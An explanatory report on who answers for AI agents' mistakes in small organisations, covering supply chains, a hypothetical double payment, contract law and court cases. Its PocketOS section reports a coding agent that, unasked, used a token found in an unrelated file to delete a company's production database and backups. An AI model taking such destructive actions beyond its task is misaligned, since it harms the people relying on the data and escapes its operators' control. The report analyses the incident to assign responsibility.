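# Accountability for AI Agents in Organisations Without In-House Technical Expertise

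## The organisation, its suppliers and its agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions in other systems, such as sending messages or paying bills. Firms use agents to manage bookings, invoices and customer enquiries, but many smaller firms employ nobody who could build, test or repair one. They buy the agent from one company, its underlying model comes from another, and any expert advice they get comes from people who also have other clients. When the agent makes a mistake, it is often unclear who must explain it and who must bear the cost. The answer depends on contract and negligence law, regulation, and management, since an organisation can only correct a mistake that someone in it can notice.

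### What makes software an agent

If a tenant tells a chatbot that only answers questions that the boiler has stopped, it may explain how to reset the boiler, and the tenant decides what to do next. An agent that receives the same message can look up the tenancy, choose a heating engineer, book a visit and pay the invoice when it arrives. Bad advice from the chatbot does harm only if somebody acts on it, but a bad payment by the agent has already left the account by the time anyone reads about it.

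*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists what agents add to large language models, the text-generating systems on which they run. People set the goal, but the agent works out how to reach it and changes its approach as new information comes in. It can use software tools, recruit other AI systems as helpers, and act directly on outside systems, for example by starting a transaction or making a payment. People therefore keep what Reed and colleagues call goal autonomy and hand over solution autonomy. In the boiler case, someone might tell the agent only to "get repairs done quickly and at a fair price", leaving it to choose the engineer, the day and how much to pay. Even someone who knows the exact goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do.

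The line between chatbots and agents is not always sharp. A program that drafts a payment for a person to approve is on the chatbot's side of it, because a human makes the final decision. But Reed and colleagues warn that people in that position may start approving things without checking them. If someone approves everything this way, the program is effectively an agent. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire explains the practical difference in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*. When an agent goes wrong, the result is a changed record or a message to a customer rather than an odd sentence on a screen, and the organisation has to answer for it.

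### The parties

The chain starts with the model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the underlying AI model and sells access to it. An integrator, which can be a large software house or one freelancer, builds the agent on that model and connects it to a customer's systems, such as its inbox, calendar and bank account. The customer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. The term "deployer" comes from the EU's AI Act, but Reed and colleagues use it for the integrator and call the customer the "user", so a statement about a deployer's duties can mean different things in different papers.

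An end user is anyone who gives the agent instructions or talks to it, whether a member of staff or a customer. An outsider is anyone the agent affects who has no contract with the firms that made it. A tenant who writes to the agent about the boiler is an end user, but is also an outsider if they have no contract with the model provider or the integrator. A neighbour who loses hot water because of a repair the agent booked is only an outsider.

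Two further parties sell expertise to the deployer. A managed service provider runs an organisation's computer systems, such as its laptops and email, for a regular fee, and may never have seen the agent. A fractional officer is a senior adviser who fills a management role, such as head of technology, for a few days a month, usually for several clients. Either may be the deployer's only technically trained contact, even if they had no part in choosing or building the agent.

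### Doing the task, answering for it, paying for it

Suppose a florist's driver leaves the flowers for a wedding at the wrong church. The driver did the task, but the shop manager, who wrote the delivery note, has to tell the owner how it happened, and the owner can reprimand the manager or give the job to someone else. The manager is accountable, which means having a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The company that took the couple's money owes them a refund because it is liable, which means having a legal duty to pay for or put right a loss.

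Any of these can be present without the others. The company can refund the couple the same afternoon without anyone finding out why the note was wrong, in which case next Saturday's flowers may also go to the wrong place. The manager can give a complete and honest explanation without returning any of the couple's money. The driver, who went exactly where the note said, may have done the job properly.

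Suppose an AI agent takes over the task. It has no job or reputation to lose, so the owner can't impose consequences on it, and it owns nothing with which to pay the couple. It will produce an explanation if asked, but Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's account of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth. Accountability and liability therefore stay with people and companies. Accountability is the difficult part for a small organisation. The florist's manager could explain the error because she knew how addresses get onto delivery notes. A manager who doesn't know how an agent picks an address still has a duty to explain the error, but lacks the knowledge to do so.

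### How common the situation is

Few small firms employ anyone whose main work is computing. In Spain, 13% of firms with 10 to 49 employees have such a specialist, compared with 40% of firms with 50 to 249 and 68% of larger ones, according to the national statistics institute (INE). INE also reports that 75% of firms with 10 to 49 employees use external providers for computing work, while 32% have their own employees do any of it. Large firms use external providers about as much (79%), but 82% also have their own staff do some of the work. Small firms therefore differ mainly in that they usually have nobody inside who can question the supplier. These figures cover only Spain and ordinary computing, and people who understand AI agents are presumably scarcer still.

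A shortage of candidates explains only some of this. Among EU firms trying to hire computer specialists, 68% of large firms could not fill every post, compared with 53% of small ones, as Euronews (2025) reported from Eurostat's 2024 data. A likelier reason is that a firm of 20 people has no full-time computing job to offer.

Enterprise Nation surveyed 1,320 firms in May 2026. Its *One in five small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 64% of small UK businesses turn to their accountant for advice on technology and 56% to an online search. In the OECD's survey *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), small and medium-sized firms most often met their need for digital skills through internet searches (32%), followed by outside consultants (29%) and personal contacts (24%). Generative AI was used for the same purpose by 21%.

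Several official series track the use of AI of any kind. The OECD (2026) publishes one for its member countries, and data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports the American series, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports the British one in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026).

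| Source | Place and date | Firms using AI | Smaller firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | OECD countries, 2025 | 20.2% | 17.4% (10–49 staff) | 52.0% (250 or more) |
| data.europa.eu | EU, 2025 | 20.0% (10 or more staff) | not given | not given |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | under 20% (up to 4 staff) | 37% (250 or more) |
| ONS | UK, June 2026 | 35% (10 or more staff) | 28% (up to 9 staff) | 49% (250 or more) |

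The rows are hard to compare because the surveys use different size limits and questions. The Census Bureau changed its wording in November 2025, from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The ONS also cites a survey of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms reported using AI, about twice its own figure. The upward trend is much clearer than the level of use. Use in the EU rose from 8.1% of firms in 2023 to 20.0% in 2025, and in the UK from about 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026.

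Some of this use began without any decision by the firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function around the turn of 2026, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. According to the paper, the figures differ because staff sometimes use AI tools that their employer has not formally adopted. An employer in that position is unlikely to have made anyone accountable for those tools.

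Agents are a small part of these totals, and the evidence on them is thin. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted them separately in *AI Adoption Research* (2026), which draws on telephone interviews with 3,500 firms of five or more staff between February and May 2025. Of those firms, 16% used AI, and 7% of the AI users had an agent, which is about 1% of all firms. The OECD's survey of smaller firms, from late 2025 and early 2026, found that 3.6% deployed agents, mainly for multi-step tasks such as handling bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. That figure is based on 1,240 answers, around three quarters of them from Japan, and the respondents were all customers of online platforms, so it is weak evidence about small firms in general. The ONS does not yet measure agents. The share at the end of 2026 is probably well above DSIT's 1%, because AI use has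 grown quickly since that survey, but no official figure confirms this.

DSIT also asked how firms had got their agents. Of the 59 firms that used one, 65% had bought a ready-made product, 10% had paid an outside developer, and 12% had built or adapted the software themselves. The remaining 13% did not know. A sample of 59 is too small to be reliable, but the "don't know" answers are striking because the interviewers had asked for the person responsible for technology and checked that this person knew the firm's systems well. In 100 longer follow-up interviews, very few businesses could define how agentic AI works. One small retailer said it bought its AI off the shelf because "we're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own."

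### When nobody in particular answers for it

Surveys also find organisations with no named person in charge of AI. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK in 2025, and a third of them did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. ITPro reports this result alongside a 2025 report from the Wharton business school, in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. The Wharton finding is stronger evidence, since the workers in Asana's survey may not have known about a contact who did exist. Neither survey singled out small firms. A firm of 20 people has fewer managers, so the job is less likely to get lost among them, but the firm is also less likely to have created the role.

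In DSIT's interviews, most businesses said that a person always reviewed what the AI produced, but the employee who had used the tool usually did the checking, and only a few firms had a set procedure. This can work for a blog post, which its author reads before publishing. It works poorly for an agent that acts while no employee is using it, because there is no obvious person to do the checking.

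### An invented letting agency

Consider an invented letting agency with 20 staff, which manages rented homes for their owners. Its agent answers tenants' messages, books repairs and pays the contractors. A two-person integrator built the agent on top of a model provider's service and connected it to the agency's inbox, repairs calendar and bank account. The agency could not have built the agent itself.

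Like most firms of its size, the invented agency employs no computer specialist. A managed service provider looks after its laptops and email for a monthly fee but was not involved with the agent. A fractional head of technology checks in every two weeks. Between those visits the agent keeps working, including at night and at weekends, alongside staff who know a lot about tenancies and boilers but very little about software.

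The agency is the deployer. Staff who give the agent instructions and tenants who write to it are end users. The tenants are also outsiders, as are the property owners, the plumbers and electricians waiting to be paid, and the next-door neighbours. The agency's director signed the order for the agent, but none of the 20 staff members' job descriptions mention it.

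## Who knows and controls what when an agent acts

On a Thursday, the invented letting agency's AI agent pays a plumber £480 for repairing a boiler. Before the money arrives, the plumber's billing software sends an automatic reminder with a new invoice number. At two o'clock on Sunday morning, the agent pays the plumber £480 again. The agency's bookkeeper finds the second payment three weeks later while checking the bank statement. The director now has to explain to the property owner how they came to pay twice for one repair.

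### One payment, from training to transfer

The model provider made the earliest choices when it picked the training data and methods, which affect how readily the model goes ahead with a request when it should stop and ask. Its staff may have seen in tests that the model sometimes mistakes a reminder for a new bill. They did not know of the agency or the plumber, so they could not have predicted this particular error or stopped this payment. But they could have trained the model differently or warned the firms that build on it.

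The integrator made most of the choices that mattered. It wrote the standing instructions, connected the agent to the agency's systems, and suggested that the agent pay anything under £500 without asking. It also added a check against paying twice, which compares the number on each new invoice with those of invoices already paid. A single test with a renumbered reminder would have shown the integrator that this check could fail. A check that compared the job and the amount would have stopped the payment.

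The agency's director told the agent to pay contractors promptly, accepted the £500 limit and gave it permission to pay from the agency's account. The director could have asked for a lower limit, or for a person to approve every payment. The bookkeeper has known for years that this plumber's reminders have new numbers. She would have spotted the flaw quickly, but nobody had shown her how the check worked.

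No person made any decisions on the Sunday morning. The agent read the reminder, found the plumber on the list of approved contractors, ran the check, found no matching number and sent the payment order. The software recorded each step and its time in a log. Anyone reading the log at that moment could have stopped the agent, but the integrator was asleep and the agency had no access to the log.

The bank's systems then confirmed that the order came through an authorised connection and that the account held enough money. The bank could see two equal payments to one plumber within a few days, but it could not tell that both were for the same boiler. The bank offers a setting that requires a second person to approve each payment. The agency had left it off because the agent would save less work if it had to wait for someone to wake up and approve a payment.

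The table shows where this left everyone in the invented case. A different contract could have given the agency better access to the logs.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | Logs it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model performs in general tests | Training, updates and terms of use | Text sent to and from the model, for as long as it keeps it |
| Integrator | How the agent and its checks work | Instructions, connections and the duplicate check | The agent's full log |
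| Agency | How its contractors send bills, and what the agent is for | The goal, the payment limit, the bank permission and the off switch | Bank statements and sent messages, but not the agent's log |
| Fractional head of technology | What to ask about such an agent | Nothing directly; could advise the director | Whatever the integrator agreed to send |
| Managed service provider | The agency's laptops and email | Staff accounts and devices | Email and login records |
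| Bank | The payee, the amount and the time | Its own payment checks | Its own payment records |
| Plumber | That there had been only one job | The numbering of reminders, and returning the money | None |

The integrator came closest to having everything it needed, but it lacked one fact that the bookkeeper could have supplied. The agency could switch the agent off at any time, but without the log it could not tell when it should. Reed and colleagues write that people overseeing an agent need logs, test results and system documentation while it is running, and possibly the authority to suspend it, but the agency had only that authority.

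### Why risks fail to reach the organisation using the agent

Reed and colleagues start from a principle they take from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, that holding someone accountable makes sense only if that party knows about a risk and can control it at the same time. With older payment software, knowledge and control usually went together. A director who sets up a standing order picks the payee, amount and date, and can predict every payment it will make.

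An agent decides how to carry out an instruction, and "pay contractors promptly" doesn't cover an odd-looking invoice. A cautious bookkeeper would have rung the plumber, but the agent paid. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent built elsewhere may have a very different tolerance for risk from the organisation using it, and that the difference is hard to detect or correct. An agent's behaviour can also drift as it accumulates interactions, so a month of correct payments is weaker evidence that the next month's will be correct than it would be for a standing order.

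The organisation could make up for some of this if its suppliers passed on what they knew. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks created earlier in the chain may never come to its attention:

- **Suppliers keep them confidential.** The model provider might regard its test results on invoices as a trade secret.
- **Nobody has noticed them.** A supplier can't warn a customer about a weakness it has never found.
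- **They arise only when parts are combined.** Giving each reminder a new number is a reasonable way to run a billing system, and comparing invoice numbers is a reasonable way to catch duplicates. The error needed both.

These reasons call for different remedies. Disclosure deals only with confidentiality. Unnoticed weaknesses call for more testing, and risks that come from combining parts call for testing the assembled agent, preferably with someone who knows how the business works. Reed and colleagues also note a practical limit to disclosure, which is that a customer has to know what to ask for. The letting agency, for example, could hardly have asked for the design of a duplicate check it didn't know existed.

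Their argument is legal, and they do not measure how often each of the three reasons applies. A small experiment suggests how little even a model provider can know in advance. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. Months later, with better models and oversight tools, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices. When the same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, users could easily manipulate it, and it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anthropic had trained the model and watched it do the same job, but could infer little from its success in one office about how it would do in the next. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, the firms that build systems on their models, and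 deployers.

### Many hands, and a chain nobody can see along

The difficulty is older than AI agents. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a "problem of many hands" in computing: when many people contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to say which of them is to blame. The person who acts just before the harm, such as whoever last clicked "approve", is easy to blame, but often someone else's decision led to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, describes four levels at which the problem occurs. A company can produce software without anyone in it being responsible for every decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate pieces, often on top of other people's code. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware, which can fail.

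AI models increase the number of people involved in making an agent. Cooper and colleagues explain that when a small company builds on a large company's trained model, it takes in the work of many people, from those who chose the data to those who decided that the model was good enough. The letting agency's integrator has two employees, but many more people helped make its agent.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the problem has also changed in kind. In the version Nissenbaum described, one company typically put the pieces together and delivered a finished product. Now each company tends to run its piece on computers it controls and sell access to it as a service. The model provider can therefore change the model after the integrator has tested the agent, and the agent may then start handling invoices differently although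 nobody at the agency or the integrator has touched it.

A company in such a chain generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with in turn, but may know nothing of the connections beyond. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The letting agency knows its integrator and probably the name of the model provider, while the model provider sees the integrator's account and may not know that any letting agency is involved. When something breaks, customers may struggle to find out where in the chain the fault arose, why, and what they can do about it. Good results for each part may not hold once the parts are combined.

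The companies also depend on each other unequally. A large provider has many customers and depends little on each, while a customer may depend on that provider for its whole product. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers can use this position to offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw them. Accountability ends up fragmented because each company can at best explain its own part, and the company that knows the most about the model has little need to answer a small customer's questions.

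Their paper is a conceptual analysis from before agents were common, so it can't show how fragmented a typical agent's chain is. Better evidence has been slow to appear. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) still describes documentation of who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

### The PocketOS deletion

One unusually well-documented incident happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database's cloud host was Railway.

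The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The most recent copy the company could find was three months old.

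Railway replied with Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both writers had an interest in the outcome, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab works for Railway, so the points on which they agree deserve the most weight. They agree on the command, the token's excessive power and the lack of any delay before the deletion. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News, Leib (2026) confirmed with both sides that Railway later restored the data. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the report contains no reply from either, so most of what is known about their part comes from Crane.

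Anthropic controlled how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle, including how far it will go to finish a task before it stops to ask. Anthropic did not control where PocketOS kept its tokens or how Railway handled deletions. Crane put off the question of how to divide responsibility between the model and the products around it.

**Cursor** controlled what the agent could do without permission. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment, and notes that it recommended human approval for sensitive operations. PocketOS had added its own written rules, but the model receives such rules only as text along with its task, and Crane calls them "advisory, not enforcing". A firmer barrier would have had to detect the danger in a request that looked like an ordinary web request to another company's service.

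**Railway** controlled what happened once the command arrived. A customer who deleted a volume by hand in Railway's dashboard could reverse the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway couldn't easily have told that an agent had sent this command, because the request carried a valid token and looked like any other automated instruction.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, restricted to one project or even one environment, but concedes that the process for creating them "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both could be partly right. The narrower tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab describes none of those meant for a company's own scripts as limited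 to one kind of task, so a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's data.

PocketOS controlled where it kept the token, what the agent could access and where its backups were stored. Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", though Crane describes this warning as buried. Keeping a recent copy of the data with another firm required less understanding of AI than any other precaution available to the four companies.

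The car rental firms had hardly any of this information. When customers came to collect vehicles on the Saturday morning, the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and wrote that the failure had reached "people who had no idea any of it was possible". A careful rental firm might have known that PocketOS used Railway, but it could not have known about the token or that a coding agent could access it. It could have asked PocketOS where the backups were and when anyone had last restored one, and it could have printed out the weekend's bookings.

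The limits on what each company could see also prolonged the damage. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on PocketOS's screen. The rental firms spent Saturday reconstructing records that still existed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Railway's chief executive contacted him on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within half an hour.

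Crane had also asked the agent why it acted as it did, and it produced a list of the rules it had broken. This "confession" made the story famous, but it is poor evidence of the cause, as is any model's account of its own reasoning. It also draws attention away from the companies. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues recall her warning that once people have blamed a computer, they tend to underestimate the part other people played.

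### Does seeing only a part excuse anyone?

A review on the legal site Jotwell concludes from Cobbe and colleagues' paper that there is often no single entity that anyone may legitimately hold accountable. Cobbe and colleagues write that some companies in a chain provide only supporting services and bear no responsibility for the outcome, that the rest bear unequal shares, and that none answers for the entire chain. Each should account for the part it controls, even if nobody saw the whole.

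The PocketOS incident is a good test of this reply because Railway changed its part of the chain within days, extending the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs. It didn't need to understand Claude, supervise Cursor or know anything about car rental, and the delay would have saved the data whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. PocketOS could likewise have kept a copy elsewhere without knowing how Railway's systems worked. Neither company had seen the whole chain, but each controlled something specific that would have prevented most of the harm.

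The cloud host needed only to expect that sooner or later something would delete a database by mistake, and the delay in its dashboard shows that it already did. If it had needed to predict the exact sequence, with the mismatched credential and the token in the wrong file, it could fairly object that this is hindsight, because a host has thousands of settings and the one that mattered stands out only afterwards. But accidental deletion is an old mistake, as is paying the same bill twice. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, similarly argues that developers put responsibility in the wrong place when they call a harm unforeseeable because the particular path to it was new. Whether a court would make them pay is a separate question.

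The reply is weaker when the harm comes from a combination of reasonable choices. Reed and colleagues accept that perhaps no supplier is fully morally responsible in such cases. The company that wrote the plumber's billing software did nothing wrong by numbering its reminders. But people chose to connect the parts and to let the result run unattended. Reed and colleagues would still hold the organisation using the agent primarily responsible, and would give each supplier a share of responsibility based on what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The integrator would then have to explain why its check covered only invoice numbers, and the director would have to explain why payments went out at night with nobody watching and why no one consulted the bookkeeper.

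To divide responsibility this way, someone has to reconstruct what happened. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through borrowed models "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". This seems right for an agent's actions, provided that somebody keeps the logs and will share them. Crane, for example, could publish the exact command that deleted his database. It is much harder to establish why the model produced that command, but Railway could fix its side of the problem without knowing why.

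Accepting ignorance as an excuse would also discourage organisations from monitoring their agents. Reed and colleagues warn that regulation can already have this effect, because a company that watches its system closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can plausibly say it didn't know. If ignorance of the problem were a full defence, the letting agency would be safer never asking for the agent's log than reading it every Monday.

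## When an agent makes a statement, a promise or a deal

The letting agency can ask the plumber to return the second £480, but a statement is harder to take back because whoever read it may already have acted on it. When an AI agent describes a policy that doesn't exist, offers a refund or accepts a contractor's price, courts and lawmakers have mostly treated its words as those of the organisation using it, without needing to know much about the software. They have found it harder to decide what happens when the other side should have noticed that something had gone wrong.

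### How one person binds another

In law, an agent is a person who deals with others on behalf of someone else, called the principal. If the owner of a furniture shop lets an assistant give discounts of up to 10%, the assistant has actual authority to do so. If the assistant gives a customer 15%, the shop may still have to honour the price, because the owner put the assistant behind the till and customers reasonably assume that whoever stands there can agree prices. This is called apparent authority. It depends on what the owner led the customer to believe, so it wouldn't help a customer who had overheard the owner say "never more than 10%".

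The owner can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the assistant sells the display sofa without permission and the owner, knowing all the facts, banks the money, the sale binds the shop as if the owner had agreed to it from the start.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe duties to the shop. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, therefore treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. A human assistant who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the owner, or even the customer, but neither can claim compensation from software.

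Apparent authority carries over to AI agents most easily, at least as a way of reasoning, because it concerns the organisation's conduct and the customer's belief. A company that puts an AI agent on its website to answer questions about refunds has led customers to think they can rely on the answers. Actual authority is harder to apply. The agent's instructions and payment limits show what the organisation wanted, but an instruction such as "get repairs done quickly and at a fair price" can be interpreted in many ways. Ratification works much as before, since a director who learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps the benefit will struggle to disown it. But the director has to know the facts, and an organisation that can't read its agent's log may not know what it is approving.

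Treating software as a tool can be harsher on the organisation than agency law would be. Under agency law, the shop can refuse the 15% discount if the customer knew the assistant had no right to give it. But someone who uses a tool is generally responsible for whatever it does, so courts have to find a similar limit in other rules, usually those on mistake.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim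 the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after the journey.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, a few days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and refused to pay.

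Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had provided the information, because companies are routinely responsible for what their staff tell customers.

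The airline also said Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. A defence based on the airline's contract terms also failed, because Air Canada never produced them.

Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and so was liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt had claimed $880, but the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages because the cheaper tickets would also have carried taxes and charges. Interest of $36.14 and fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

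The decision does not bind other courts, and neither side had a lawyer. Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about the liability of people who used pre-programmed tools. It still matters to an organisation that doesn't understand its own software, because the tribunal decided the case without any information from Air Canada about what kind of chatbot it had. Not providing that information probably hurt the airline, which had nothing to show that it had taken care. Its defence based on contract terms failed for lack of evidence, so another company with clear terms might do better.

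### Google's summaries in Munich

Moffatt was a customer who believed a false answer, but an AI system can also make false statements about people who never asked it anything. In a German case, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, had wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams. The Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, dates the ruling to 12 June, but PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, which draws on a certified copy of the judgment, dates it to 28 May.

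German law had long shielded Google from direct liability for what other people's websites say. PPC Land reports that the court refused to extend this protection to the summaries because they were in Google's own words and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court was also concerned that, if Google were not liable, victims would have nobody to hold responsible. Someone harmed by an ordinary search result can sue the website that published it, but no website had published these claims.

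Google argued that users could check the summaries for themselves. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, the court answered that each summary was a complete statement that readers could understand by itself, with no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that Google was undercutting its own product by presenting it as largely untrustworthy. The argument is also weak in a case like this because the publishers had no way to make anyone check. It failed in Moffatt's case too, even though the person who could have checked was the one who lost money.

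Security Management, a trade magazine, reported that Google would appeal, but in its statement in the same article Google said only that it was reviewing the decision, "which is not yet final". The ruling therefore has only the authority of a temporary order from a court of first instance. Its reasoning is also new. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

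Google had trained the model, built the feature and published the result, so the judges did not have to decide whether a model provider, an integrator or a deployer was responsible. Suppose the invented letting agency's AI agent told a contractor that a tenant was a fraudster. The message would go out under the agency's name, and the Munich court's reasoning would probably make it the agency's own statement, but the court did not decide such a case.

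### Contracts that no person has read

Lawmakers dealt with automated contracts before today's AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person knew of it or read its terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. In their official comments, the drafters treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the rules if that happened.

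The American act's special rule for errors protects only the human on the other side. A tenant who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel the transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they report it promptly, and they give up whatever they received. An organisation whose own program makes a mistake has to rely on the general law of mistake.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. That person cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The model law is a template and has no legal force until a country enacts it.

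Article 8 makes an exception, which UNCITRAL prints in square brackets as an option for each country. The other party may not rely on the system's action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the letting agency's agent ordered 40 boilers for a one-bedroom flat, the supplier should have realised that nobody wanted them. If it ordered one boiler at 8% above the usual price, the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the agency would have to pay. The first condition could cause more disputes when the user has no technical staff, because an ordinary letting agency might reasonably not expect many errors that its integrator would have predicted, and the article's wording does not make clear whose expectations set the standard.

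Businesses can also agree on their own rule in advance. A European Law Institute project is preparing standard terms for this, but *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

### Whose knowledge counts

A test based on what the other party knew is awkward to apply when that party is also using software. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. Orders dried up, and B2C2's program fell back on an emergency price built into its code, ten bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform was closing the positions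 of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and automatically bought ether for them at that price. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had never meant to pay such a price. In Singapore, as in England, one side's mistake about a term makes a contract void only if the other side knew of it. No human at B2C2 had known of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* describes the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The test covers the period from when the program is written until the contract is formed. B2C2's programmer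 had set the price as a precaution and had no such knowledge, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract.

That programmer, Maxime Boonen, was also a director of B2C2, so the court never had to separate the programmer's knowledge from the company's. The letting agency's agent, however, was set up by a separate firm, the integrator. Suppose a supplier's website lists a £480 heating pump at £48 because of a misplaced decimal point, and the agent orders ten. The integrator had set the agent to buy whenever a price fell by 90%, knowing that such prices are nearly always errors. Nobody at the agency knew about this setting.

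If only the staff's knowledge counts, the agency can try to keep the pumps by pleading ignorance. Counting the integrator's knowledge as well gives a fairer result here. But the agency could then be treated as knowing things it had no means of finding out, and a freelancer who writes software for a customer isn't necessarily that customer's agent in the legal sense. *Quoine* does not settle whether the integrator's knowledge should count.

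It is also less useful for AI agents than for B2C2's program. That program always produced the same output from the same input, so Boonen's intentions were a reasonable guide to what it would do. An AI agent might order the pumps even though nobody had thought about misplaced decimal points. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind is relevant when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

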